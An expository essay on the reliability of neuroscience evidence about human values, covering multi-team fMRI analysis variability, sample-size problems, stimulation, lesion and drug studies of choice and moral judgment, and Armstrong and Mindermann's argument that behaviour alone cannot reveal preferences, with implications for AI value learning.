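To get a correlation from brain scans, researchers have to correct for head movement, decide how much to blur the images to reduce noise, fit a statistical model and choose a cut-off for significance. To find out how much these choices matter, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave the same brain scans to 70 teams (*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, 2020).

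The scans came from 108 people who accepted or rejected a series of gambles. Each gamble offered an equal chance of winning one amount of money and losing another. For half the participants, the possible losses were half the size of the possible gains, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The other half saw gains and losses from the same range.

Earlier studies had suggested that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum rises with the possible gain. Researchers disagreed about whether a larger possible loss reduces activity in the same regions, as one would expect if those regions encode gains and losses on a single scale, or increases activity in regions associated with negative emotion, such as the amygdala. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses using their usual methods.

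| Hypothesis | Teams that reported a significant result |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal activity falls as the possible loss grows, in the group with smaller losses | 84.3% |
| The same, in the group with equal ranges | Between 21.4% and 37.1% |
| Ventromedial prefrontal activity rises with the possible gain (one hypothesis per group) | Between 21.4% and 37.1% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with the possible gain (one hypothesis per group) | Between 21.4% and 37.1% |
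| Amygdala activity rises with the possible loss (one hypothesis per group, and one comparing the groups) | 5.7% for each |

No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, where 50% would be the most disagreement possible. An average of less than a third of teams reported a significant result, which was lower than researchers expected. In prediction markets, where people bet on the outcomes, traders who had not analysed the data expected an average of 69%, and members of the teams expected 60%.

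Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. When testing the effect of gains in the group with smaller losses, seven teams produced maps that showed the opposite pattern from most of the others. Four of these teams used models that didn't properly separate the response to a larger gain from the response to doing the task at all. Other differences came from defensible choices. For example, teams with smoother maps were more likely to report significant results.

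The teams agreed more about the overall pattern of activity than about the hypotheses. Before applying a cut-off, each team had a map of how strong the evidence was at every point in the brain. The average correlation between two teams' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 across hypotheses. Within the largest cluster of similar teams, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.85.

Teams with similar maps can report opposite results because of a cut-off. If a point counts as active when its statistic exceeds 3, a team that gets 3.1 will report activity there and a team that gets 2.9 will not. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the apparent disagreement to cut-offs. It displays maps from nine of the teams with the weaker results left visible, and most show similar patterns that differ in strength. It also shows that results based on a cut-off can be unstable. In one analysis of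 the gambling data, removing a single person from a group of up to 47 reduced the number of active clusters by 25% in one case and increased it by 18% in another.

But different cut-offs don't fully explain why the teams disagreed. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one cut-off and one definition of each region to all the maps, the answers still varied about as much as before, so the strength of the evidence itself depended on the analysis. This matters less to a researcher who wants to know roughly where the brain responds to gains than to one who wants to use the size of the response to calculate how much a person minds losing money.

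Combining the maps from all the teams gave clearer results and supported four of the hypotheses, including that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex falls as possible losses grow, in both groups. Bartra and colleagues had found little evidence about this, so the result adds to the case that the region represents value. However, all 70 analyses used the same participants, so they don't count as independent experiments. Methods for combining analyses can also hide errors. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* presents one such method, which assumes that every analysis is correct, but at least four of the teams had fitted the wrong model.

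### Choosing a region after seeing the data

Researchers can also mislead themselves by using the same data to choose a brain region and to measure its response. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping".

Suppose researchers scan 20 people, measure their honesty and calculate its correlation with activity at 10,000 independent points in the brain. Even if honesty is unrelated to activity at every point, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.75. If the researchers call the point where they found it the "honesty region" and report its correlation, they are reporting a chance result. The expected correlation at the same point in another 20 people is zero.

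A stricter significance test makes researchers less likely to pick out a point with no real effect. But the measured correlations still tend to be too large, because the points that pass are disproportionately those where chance has exaggerated a real effect.

The solution is to choose the region using some of the data and measure the response in the rest, called held-out data. *Neural signatures of reinforcement learning correlate with strategy adoption during spatial navigation* repeated its group analysis 27 times, each time leaving out a different person, locating the peak of the value signal in the others, and then measuring the signal near that peak in the person left out. These measurements weren't completely independent, because each search for a peak started from the one found using everyone's data. Choosing the region from an earlier study of different people would avoid this problem.

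### Differences between people

Sample size matters most when researchers try to link differences between people's brains to differences in how they think or behave. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) estimated how strong such links usually are in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, using three data sets totaling about 50,000 people. They compared cortical thickness, and how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together at rest, with measures such as cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms.

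The correlations were very weak. Among 3,928 children in one of the data sets, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the strongest 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that was replicated in a separate sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people.

A typical imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that with so few participants, a correlation could easily miss the true value by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions by chance. They calculated that researchers would need about 9,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, after correcting for the number of tests. In samples of fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of the correlations replicated.

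Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 19 people, as in the charity experiment, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.16, any significant result in the right direction will be at least 0.46, nearly three times the true value. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published correlations tend to be exaggerated.

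These figures are only a rough guide to research on values, because Marek and colleagues didn't study moral principles and took most of their measures of brain function from people at rest. A task that made people choose between money and honesty might reveal stronger links, but the correlations were about as weak when the researchers compared 86 measures of brain activity during tasks with 39 measures of behaviour.

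Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argue that studies could need fewer people if they used models that combine signals from across the brain instead of testing each point separately. Marek and colleagues had also found that such models do better. Their best model predicted people's acquired knowledge with a correlation of 0.39 in new participants, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection. But on average, the correlations from such models fell from 0.46 in the people used to build them to 0.17 in new people, so a model's success in its original sample is weak evidence of how well it will do elsewhere.

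*Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) focuses instead on how studies are designed. One option is to recruit more people with extreme scores. Suppose the correlation between a brain measure and selfishness is 0.1 in the general population, so that a single test would need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If researchers recruit enough very selfish and very generous people to double the spread of scores, the correlation rises to about 0.2 and they need only about 200 people. They would then have to remember that the correlation in the general population is still only 0.1.

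Researchers still commonly recommend thousands of participants for ordinary designs. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* repeats this recommendation after failing to confirm an earlier result, but stresses that the failure doesn't prove that personality and brain organisation are unrelated.

### Tracking one person

Studies that follow changes within each person need far fewer participants than studies that compare people. Suppose 25 people each rate 100 snacks in a scanner. Researchers who want to know whether brain activity follows a person's ratings have 2,500 pairs of measurements. If they want to know whether people with stronger responses are more selfish, they have only 25 pairs, and showing everyone more snacks won't add any.

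Experimenters can also increase the differences within a person. They can offer the woman foods she loves and foods she can't stand, but they can't easily make her more selfish. And comparing her responses with one another cancels out the effects of stable features of her body, such as the layout of her blood vessels, that might make her signal stronger or weaker than someone else's.

Marek and colleagues make a similar distinction. They found that 25 people are enough for an accurate map of how the brain is organised on average, and they recommend studying changes within people where possible. The finding that the striatum responds more to larger rewards is therefore much more reliable than the finding that selfish people's striatums respond more strongly to money.

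Collecting more data from each person reduces random error, but it can't correct a poor statistical model or show whether the activity represents value or attention. The gambling study also tracked changes within people, as the possible gains and losses varied from one gamble to the next, and the 70 teams still disagreed.

### Checking findings before using them

Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, proposed systematically re-examining research on the neuropsychology of human values before engineers rely on it for AI systems that learn what people value by watching what they do. If such a system starts with a roughly correct picture of human values, it needs fewer examples and may make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns.

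A wrong starting picture has the opposite effect. Suppose a finding that later fails to replicate has left an AI 90% confident that the woman cares more about comfort than honesty. Suppose also that she is twice as likely to tell an awkward truth if she cares more about honesty than if she cares more about comfort. The AI would have to see her tell four awkward truths before concluding that she probably cares more about honesty. If it had started with no opinion, it would have needed to see only one.

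Nobody can repeat every experiment, so Sarma and colleagues suggested concentrating on "linchpin" results, which would greatly increase confidence in a whole body of research if they held up. Researchers would nominate studies on a public wiki, then debate them until they agreed on what to do. Sarma and colleagues modelled the proposal on the work of the Center for Open Science, which had organised projects to repeat important experiments in psychology and cancer biology.

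The proposal covers disputes between theories as well as individual results. For example, some researchers think emotions are programs that evolution built into the brain, while others think people mostly construct them through social inference. A single experiment is unlikely to settle such a dispute, so Sarma and colleagues recommended workshops and special journal issues. They left open which studies to include and who would coordinate the work.

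The experiments in which people traded money for food or for a look at a face would be an obvious choice for replication, because much of the human evidence for a common currency depends on them. The gambling study suggests that several teams should analyse the new data, since a single team could repeat the mistakes of the original analysis. The new experiments should also separate value from attention and confidence. If an original experiment confused them, an exact copy would probably get the same result, and researchers would still not know which of them the brain activity reflected.

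## Do value judgments change when the underlying system is changed?

Brain scans can't show whether the activity they record helps to produce a judgment. To find out, researchers have changed brain activity with electric currents in monkeys and with magnetic pulses and drugs in people, and they have studied patients with brain damage. Choices and moral judgments do change, though sometimes by less than a simple theory of value signals would predict. It is hard to tell whether the person's values have changed or whether something else that the judgment depends on has changed.

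### What makes something part of a mechanism

Suppose a bright red apple catches the woman's eye, and this both increases activity in her orbitofrontal cortex and makes her more likely to take the apple. The activity would then predict her choice even if it didn't influence it. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while other causes of Y stay the same. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. For example, if an electric current applied to the woman's orbitofrontal cortex changed her choices only by making her eyes water, the change would not be evidence that activity there influences what she chooses.

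In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver used this idea to develop a test, called mutual manipulability, for which parts of a system belong to a mechanism. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and engaging the behaviour changes the part. Damage to the brainstem cells that keep the woman awake would stop her from choosing a snack, but if those cells fire in the same way whether she is choosing or watching a blank screen, they are only a background condition. Her blush when she owns up about the vase also fails the test, because a cream that prevented it wouldn't change what she thinks about lying.

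Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that engaging a behaviour can't be an intervention in Woodward's sense. Choosing a snack partly consists of neurons firing, so it can't be a separate event that makes them fire. This is more of a problem for Craver's definition than for experiments. An experimenter who puts snacks on a screen changes what the woman sees, which is separate from what her neurons do. Imaging studies use changes like this to test one half of Craver's condition, and studies of stimulation, drugs and brain damage test the other half.

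### Stimulating value cells in monkeys

Cells that track the value of grape juice lie among cells that track the value of apple juice, so an electrode can't stimulate one group alone. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, got around this by using the fact that each group adapts to its own range of values. If a current raises the firing of both groups by the same fraction f of their firing range, it should act like an increase in both values, with a larger increase for the juice whose values cover the wider range:

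change in relative value = f × (range of A − range of B) / value of one drop of B

The relative value is the number of drops of B that the monkey treats as equal to one drop of A. For example, if f is 0.05, the value of A ranges from 0 to 10, and the value of B ranges from 0 to 4, the current adds 0.5 to the value of A and 0.2 to the value of B. If a drop of B is worth 1, a monkey that treated one drop of A as equal to 2 drops of B should now treat it as equal to 2.3 drops, because 2 + 0.5 = 2.3 + 0.2.

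Ballesta and colleagues tested this prediction in two monkeys over 97 sessions, stimulating on about half the trials. The monkeys' choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range, and the correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was at least 0.34. In 33 pairs of sessions, the researchers kept the same juices and left the electrode in place, changing only the amounts on offer. The bias still followed the ranges, so the position of the electrode couldn't explain it.

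One referee suggested another explanation in the published *Peer Review File*. The current may have stopped the monkeys from evaluating either juice, so they fell back on the one they usually chose, which also tended to have the wider range. Ballesta and colleagues responded by analysing 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, and found a larger effect than in the full set.

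A separate experiment used stronger currents and showed the juices one after the other. The monkeys became biased against whichever juice was on the screen during the stimulation. Another referee pointed out that strong currents can affect nerve fibres passing through the area and so disrupt other regions. To reduce this risk, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* used currents of 5 to 15 microamps, about a tenth as strong. The monkeys' choices became less consistent when the current came during the second offer, when they could compare the two. The relative value of the juices did not change. The monkeys also made no more errors, took no longer to respond, and were no more likely to favour one side or repeat their last choice, so loss of interest or habit is unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

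Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents has produced conflicting results. When Kuwabara and colleagues inactivated part of it in mice, the relative values of juices changed erratically and the mice's choices became more variable. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no effect on rats' choices between goods, and the same group had found none when it inactivated the lateral part of the region. The 2018 inactivation clearly worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward took more effort than the last. The results may differ because of the species, the exact area or the task, but the region doesn't seem to be necessary for every choice between goods.

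Padoa-Schioppa, who led the monkey work, told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably also helps people choose a career or a spouse. The stimulation experiments are strong evidence about monkeys choosing juice, but applying them to marriage is a guess. Human patients provide only limited evidence, even about simpler choices.

### Choosing after brain damage

If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex held a person's only scale of value, people with damage there should struggle to rank options at all. Earlier studies had found that such patients were more likely to choose in cycles, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) pointed out that this could happen either because a patient has no consistent ranking or because the ranking varies from moment to moment.

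They tested 13 people with damage to the region, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, and saw some pairs 15 times. If a person draws each choice from a changing set of consistent rankings, the probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For example, someone who chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must choose A over C at least 60% of the time. None of the 39 tests on patients with ventromedial damage showed a significant violation of conditions like this, compared with six of the 90 tests on the other participants.

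The patients' preferences did vary more. They chose in cycles 9.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. But the figure was 9.1% for people with other frontal damage, so this measure doesn't show that the ventromedial region has a special role. In a model of their choices and response times, only the ventromedial patients had unusually high variability. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of human lesion studies, describes the effects on consistency as small and notes that some studies don't find them and that patients can still make decisions readily. The region seems to help people evaluate things consistently, but other parts of the brain can evidently support a ranking without it.

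### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that make dopamine. Dopamine agonists, a common treatment, activate the receptors that dopamine would normally act on. Some patients who take them start gambling compulsively.

According to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, between 1.7% and 6.1% of people with Parkinson's disease gamble pathologically, compared with a lifetime rate of about 0.9% to 2.5% in the general public. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, put the rate at 4.2%. About 45% of its respondents reported at least one impulse control problem, most often binge eating (23.2%) or compulsive shopping (15.1%). *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies whose estimates for impulse control disorders as a whole ranged from 2.6% to 34.8% of patients.

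All the problems in the European survey were more common among patients taking agonists than among those who had never taken them, and most were also more common than among those who had stopped. This suggests that the drugs contribute, but the patients were not randomly assigned to treatments. Gambling is also more common in patients who developed Parkinson's young or have a history of addiction, and doctors may prescribe differently for them. Following the same patients before, during and after treatment would be a better test.

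One explanation involves the reward prediction error. If a drug keeps the receptors active when dopamine dips after a disappointing result, the brain may learn less from losing a bet than from winning one. Another explanation is that the drugs weaken inhibition. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* implicates both the reward and inhibition systems, but says researchers still don't understand the mechanism well.

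These explanations imply different things about what a patient values. Suppose a man on an agonist gambles every evening. If he gladly bans himself from the betting site each morning and then looks for a way around the ban at night, his control has probably weakened while his opinion of gambling has stayed the same. If he sees no reason for a ban, he may have come to value gambling more, or to expect to win.

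### Moral judgments after brain damage

Greene's dual-process theory holds that an emotional response makes people reject harms such as pushing the stranger off the footbridge. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied patients with prefrontal damage to help determine whether emotion influences the judgment or only follows it. If emotion only follows the judgment, people who have lost much of their emotional response should still judge normally.

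The researchers studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. Their intelligence was generally intact, but they had weak bodily responses to disturbing pictures, and most had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 people whose brain damage spared regions important for emotion, and with 12 healthy people. Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios.

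| Scenarios | Number | Odds ratio for approval against healthy people | Odds ratio against other brain-damaged people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Impersonal harm | 11 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Personal harm | 21 | 2.81 | 3.30 |
| Personal harm, hard cases only | 13 | 4.70 | 5.38 |

An odds ratio of 4.70 is a large effect. If healthy people approved of a harm 40% of the time, their odds of approving would be 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Multiplying by 4.70 gives odds of 3.13, so patients would approve about 76% of the time.

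Patients judged non-moral and impersonal cases normally, so they weren't saying yes to everything. Like people without the damage, they also rejected the action in all eight easy personal cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of raising it. The damage is therefore unlikely to have only made their answers more random, as it seems to do to choices between chocolate bars, because random answers would have included some approvals in these cases.

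The main weakness is that there were only six patients, and one of the comparisons for hard cases only just reached significance after correction for multiple tests. Another weakness is that the question in the scenarios, "Would you … in order to …?", is about what someone would do, so a patient could think it wrong to push the stranger and still answer yes.

Other evidence mostly agrees with the finding. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two more studies in which patients with this damage were more willing to harm one person to help several. But *Moral reasoning, moral decision-making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* notes that in some studies of brain injury, patients' judgments were not more utilitarian, though their reasons for them were less developed. Those studies didn't repeat Koenigs's exactly, so they limit how far the result extends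 more than they contradict it.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unusually many unfair offers. Koenigs and colleagues attribute these rejections to poorly controlled anger, and the patients' answers to the dilemmas to weak concern for others, which suggests that the patients don't lack emotion altogether.

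### Disrupting judgments about intentions

Suppose a man believes a bridge is about to collapse and sends a friend across it, but it holds. Most people would condemn him because of what he believed. If he thought the bridge was safe and it collapsed, most would be more forgiving. *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Young, Camprodon and colleagues, 2010) tested whether such judgments depend on a region towards the back of the right side of the brain that people use when thinking about other minds.

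They disrupted the region with magnetic pulses, before the judgment in one experiment and during it in another. In both, participants relied less on the person's beliefs than when the pulses went to a control site. In particular, participants judged failed attempts at harm less harshly. The control site matters because magnetic stimulation makes a clicking noise and taps the scalp wherever it is aimed, which could affect concentration.

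Later findings are less consistent. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulating the region sometimes mainly changes judgments of attempted harms and sometimes mainly changes judgments of accidental ones. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, passed a weak current between the two sides of the head. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, one direction of current reduced blame for failed attempts, while the other increased blame for successful harms. Because each current affects the two sides in opposite ways, the experiment can't show which side was responsible.

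Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt either the temporoparietal junction or the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex while people considered moral dilemmas. Disrupting the prefrontal site reduced utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, and disrupting the temporoparietal site reduced them for impersonal ones. The prefrontal result fits Greene's view that utilitarian answers need cognitive control. But both effects appeared when the pulses came 2.5 seconds into the decision, one of four timings tested. Two sites, two kinds of dilemma and four timings make 16 possible effects. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would be a better than even chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level, so the timing needs confirming.

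### A drug that makes people less willing to harm

In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin. The drug made them less likely to accept personal harms like the one in the footbridge case. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Both effects were stronger in people with more empathy.

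Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex shifts both kinds of response in the opposite direction. Crockett and colleagues argue that serotonin makes people more averse to harming others. This would explain both results, because rejecting an offer costs the other player money.

But serotonin may also help people hold back from acting. According to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, it seems to matter most when both aversion and inhibition are involved. Greater inhibition would also make someone less likely to push the stranger. To separate the two effects, researchers could use a case in which a person will be harmed unless the participant presses a button. Greater aversion to harm should make the participant more willing to press it, while greater inhibition should make them less willing.

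*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment that used real electric shocks instead of stories. People decided how much money they would give up to spare themselves or a stranger some pain. Citalopram increased this amount in both cases, without changing how painful the shocks felt or how impulsively people responded in a separate test. This is better evidence that the drug affects how bad harm seems.

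It still doesn't follow that citalopram makes people reluctant to cause harm of any kind, because the dilemmas in the 2010 experiment involved harm to innocent people. *Normal Human Variation* gives the example of an airline passenger who overpowered a terrorist while others stayed in their seats, and warns against assuming that the drug would have stopped him.

### Changed values or changed inputs?

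Suppose a drug makes the woman say she would no longer own up about the vase. The drug may have made her care less about honesty, or it may have changed what she notices, remembers or imagines.

Attention is the easiest of these to measure. People tend to choose whatever they look at longest, even if they had rated it lower. In *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, Vaidya and Fellows (2015) measured this bias in 33 people with frontal damage and 27 healthy people. Damage to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex strengthened the bias, but ventromedial damage had no effect on it. Researchers who recorded only choices could have mistaken the dorsomedial patients' stronger bias for a change in what they liked.

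Testing the role of memory and imagination requires a different method. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* compared how 12 patients and 41 healthy people chose between a small amount of money now and a larger amount later. The patients were less willing to wait, but both groups became more willing when asked to imagine personal events at the time of the later payment. The patients could therefore use an imagined future when prompted, so they weren't impatient simply because they couldn't picture one. Researchers studying the woman could likewise ask her to picture her friend's reaction and see whether she changes her mind.

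The hippocampus is essential for memory and for imagining scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with hippocampal damage approved of pushing the stranger less often than healthy people and had stronger bodily responses. If ventromedial patients approved only because they couldn't picture the scene, hippocampal patients should have approved more often than healthy people too.

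A change in how someone understands a case can also look like a change in values. Young's participants may have lost track of what the man believed about the bridge, or they may have known it and given it less weight. Asking them what he believed right after they made the judgment would help distinguish the two. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that ventromedial patients also tend to judge by outcomes and neglect intentions, so the same check would be useful for them.

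Weakness or tiredness could also be mistaken for a change in value judgments. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, participants could rest or squeeze hard to earn rewards for themselves or for someone else. The 25 patients with ventromedial damage squeezed less hard for the other person than either the 15 patients with damage elsewhere or the 40 healthy people did. Participants also worked for their own rewards so that the researchers could check whether the patients were just weak or tired. Within the ventromedial region, medial damage made people less helpful, while lateral damage made them more helpful than patients with damage outside the region, so averaging over the whole region would hide opposite effects.

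If the woman remembers what happened, can picture her friend's reaction, takes a day to think and still says she would stay silent, the drug has probably changed how much weight she gives honesty in this decision. She might still believe that people should be honest. To find out whether the drug had changed that belief, researchers would have to ask her about it directly and test her on cases that don't involve vases or friends.

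## Would complete knowledge of the mechanism settle what a person values?

The tests on the woman who took the drug distinguish a change in her values from a change in what she remembers or imagines. Researchers choose how to draw this distinction before the experiment starts, and their measurements don't determine it.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is not enough to reveal what she values. Armstrong later argued that knowing the algorithm that produces the behaviour is not enough either. Details about how someone decides can still help, but only when combined with assumptions about what counts as a preference.

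### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is for her. A planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, π, and contains all her rationality and all her biases:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

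Suppose the woman takes the biscuit. Each row of this table describes a planner and a reward function that would produce her choice.

| Account | Reward for apple | Reward for biscuit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the biscuit whatever the rewards are |
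| Tempted dieter | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward, except when tired and near something sweet |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. In each, one component is trivial and the other just restates what she did. A friend might describe her as a tempted dieter, but that account fits her choice no better than the others do.

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. This problem is worse than two familiar ones. Doubling all her rewards wouldn't change her choices, but it wouldn't change how she ranks the options either. Different rewards can also explain the same choices when she always chooses perfectly, but an observer could then narrow them down by seeing her in many different environments. Neither fact helps an observer work out the rewards of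 someone who makes mistakes of an unknown kind.

This could have serious consequences for anyone trying to help her. Suppose an assistant has to buy her a snack and knows only that her rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it buys a biscuit, and she loves apples and hates biscuits, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, which is the largest possible loss, 2. Choosing by coin toss would reduce the worst-case expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

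### Why simple explanations don't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of the planner and reward function together by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

If a pair fits the woman's behaviour, applying its planner to its reward function generates that behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, since each consists of a program for her behaviour plus a few extra lines. For the indifferent pair, those lines only have to set the rewards to zero.

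Suppose the shortest program for her behaviour is a million bits long. A degenerate pair might add 100 bits, while describing her as a tempted dieter might add 5,000, because that account has to specify which of her choices are lapses and how bad each one is. A standard way of favouring simple theories is to halve a theory's probability for every extra bit, which would favour the degenerate pair by a factor of 2^4,900.

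Simplicity also doesn't help us tell a sensible account of someone's values from its opposite. We can reverse the sign of every reward in the account of the tempted dieter, then have the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but in the new account the woman hates everything she loved in the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and that reversing the signs adds little complexity. They give examples to support their conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, but they don't prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a buyer's values would have to specify how much of the price came from this bias, and why the bias seems to be stronger for chocolate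 than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people gave different answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

A reader of Armstrong's later work objected that dividing a system into parts often makes it easier to describe. For example, separating what each hockey team wants from how it plays makes it easy to explain what happens when the teams switch ends. If brains are similar, the shortest program for the woman's behaviour might already have a separate part for her preferences. Armstrong replied that the divisions that most shorten a program probably won't separate preferences from everything else. Even if the reader is right, a sensible account would only be as simple as the degenerate ones and its own opposite, so we still couldn't identify it by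 its simplicity.

The proof makes an assumption about programming languages, because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the right account of the woman and every other account takes millions of characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a few operations have short programs. These include applying a planner to a reward function, reversing both signs, and turning a description of behaviour into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does. Ordinary programming languages can do all of this in a few lines. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but allowing the special language wouldn't help much in finding the right account, because its inventor would have to know that account already.

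Considering a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either. The greedy pair runs slowly because it compares every possible action with what the woman would do, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as a program for her behaviour alone.

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They regard the theorem as an instance of the is-ought gap, although it concerns what a person values, not whether she is right to value it.

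### Reading the algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which looking inside the person seems to help. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which beats almost any hand he could hold, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. Either of two programs could have produced her decision:

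| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if the estimate is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

Someone who found the first program in Alice's head would conclude that she wants the money, and someone who found the second would conclude that she wants to lose. But both conclusions depend on the name "chance of winning", and neurons don't come with names. If a programmer renamed "chance of winning" to "chance of losing" in the second program, it would run exactly as before but seem to describe someone who wants to win and thinks Bob is bluffing.

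Armstrong later distinguished three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent would do in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, including its modules and how they connect, but the modules have meaningless names. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that explain what the modules do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". He thinks favouring simplicity works well for choosing between algorithms that produce the same behaviour, but not for choosing labels.

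A complete wiring diagram of the woman's brain would be white-box knowledge. Suppose it shows two modules that receive information from her senses and pass signals to a third, the action selector, which picks the snack. An observer could label the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way around, without changing the diagram. The observer could also move the boundaries between modules. If the action selector expands to include nearly everything, the other two modules only carry signals, and the woman has an indifferent planner. If the preferences module expands instead, she has a greedy planner.

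To rule out such labels, the observer needs structural assumptions about which part of an agent counts as its preferences, beliefs or biases. Armstrong suggests, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If the experimenter tells the woman that the apple is bruised, and the first module changes at once while the second stays the same, the first module probably contains her beliefs. The rule is sensible, but her appetite can change a lot between breakfast and lunch, so a strict version might classify her hunger as a belief.

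Other structural assumptions could come from everyday knowledge of people, for example that shouting and a red face are signs of anger. Armstrong hoped that a few assumptions like these would let a program work out the rest. But he acknowledged that preferences, beliefs and biases might be too tangled to separate, even with many examples.

Steven Byrnes questioned whether there would be anything to label. Preferences might not be part of the algorithm at all. They might be something that onlookers calculate from many of its parts:

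preferences = f(a, b, c, d, …)

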